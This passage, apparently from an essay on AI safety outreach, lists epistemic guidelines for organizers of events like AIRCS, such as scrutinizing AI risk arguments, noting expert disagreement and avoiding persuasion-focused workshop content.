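- Write out each argument in detail and look for its weak points. If it assumes something about AI systems, ask a machine learning expert whether present systems are like that.
- When citing experts' estimates of the danger, mention how widely experts disagree.
- Read the texts during the meeting, so that everyone is discussing what is in them.
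- Ask participants to summarize the argument, then to make a strong case for it and against it.
- Invite disagreement, but challenge bad objections as well as bad arguments.
- Don't enter a conversation in order to persuade someone. Help people who are already motivated to apply for opportunities.
- Stay in touch with machine learning researchers outside AI safety.

The contributor also considered two reasons to worry less. People may do useful work without understanding for themselves why AI could be dangerous, and organizers might have better uses for their time. The first is plausible for an accountant at a research institute, but a researcher who misunderstands the danger may spend years working on a problem that doesn't exist.

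AIRCS followed some of these rules before anyone wrote them down. For instance, Shlegeris kept asking participants what was wrong with his arguments. But this works less well when the person asking also decides whom to hire.

The contributor lists rationality workshops as a possible extra, but warns that they should aim to improve people's thinking, not to make people take unconventional ideas seriously. By Salamon's own account, AIRCS did some of what the contributor warns against, because she featured internal double crux largely for how often it persuaded people that AI risk was real. Organizers can guard against this by deciding in advance how they will choose lessons. They could keep the ones that improve participants' forecasts on ordinary subjects, and wait until the curriculum is settled before asking whether a lesson changed anyone's mind about AI.
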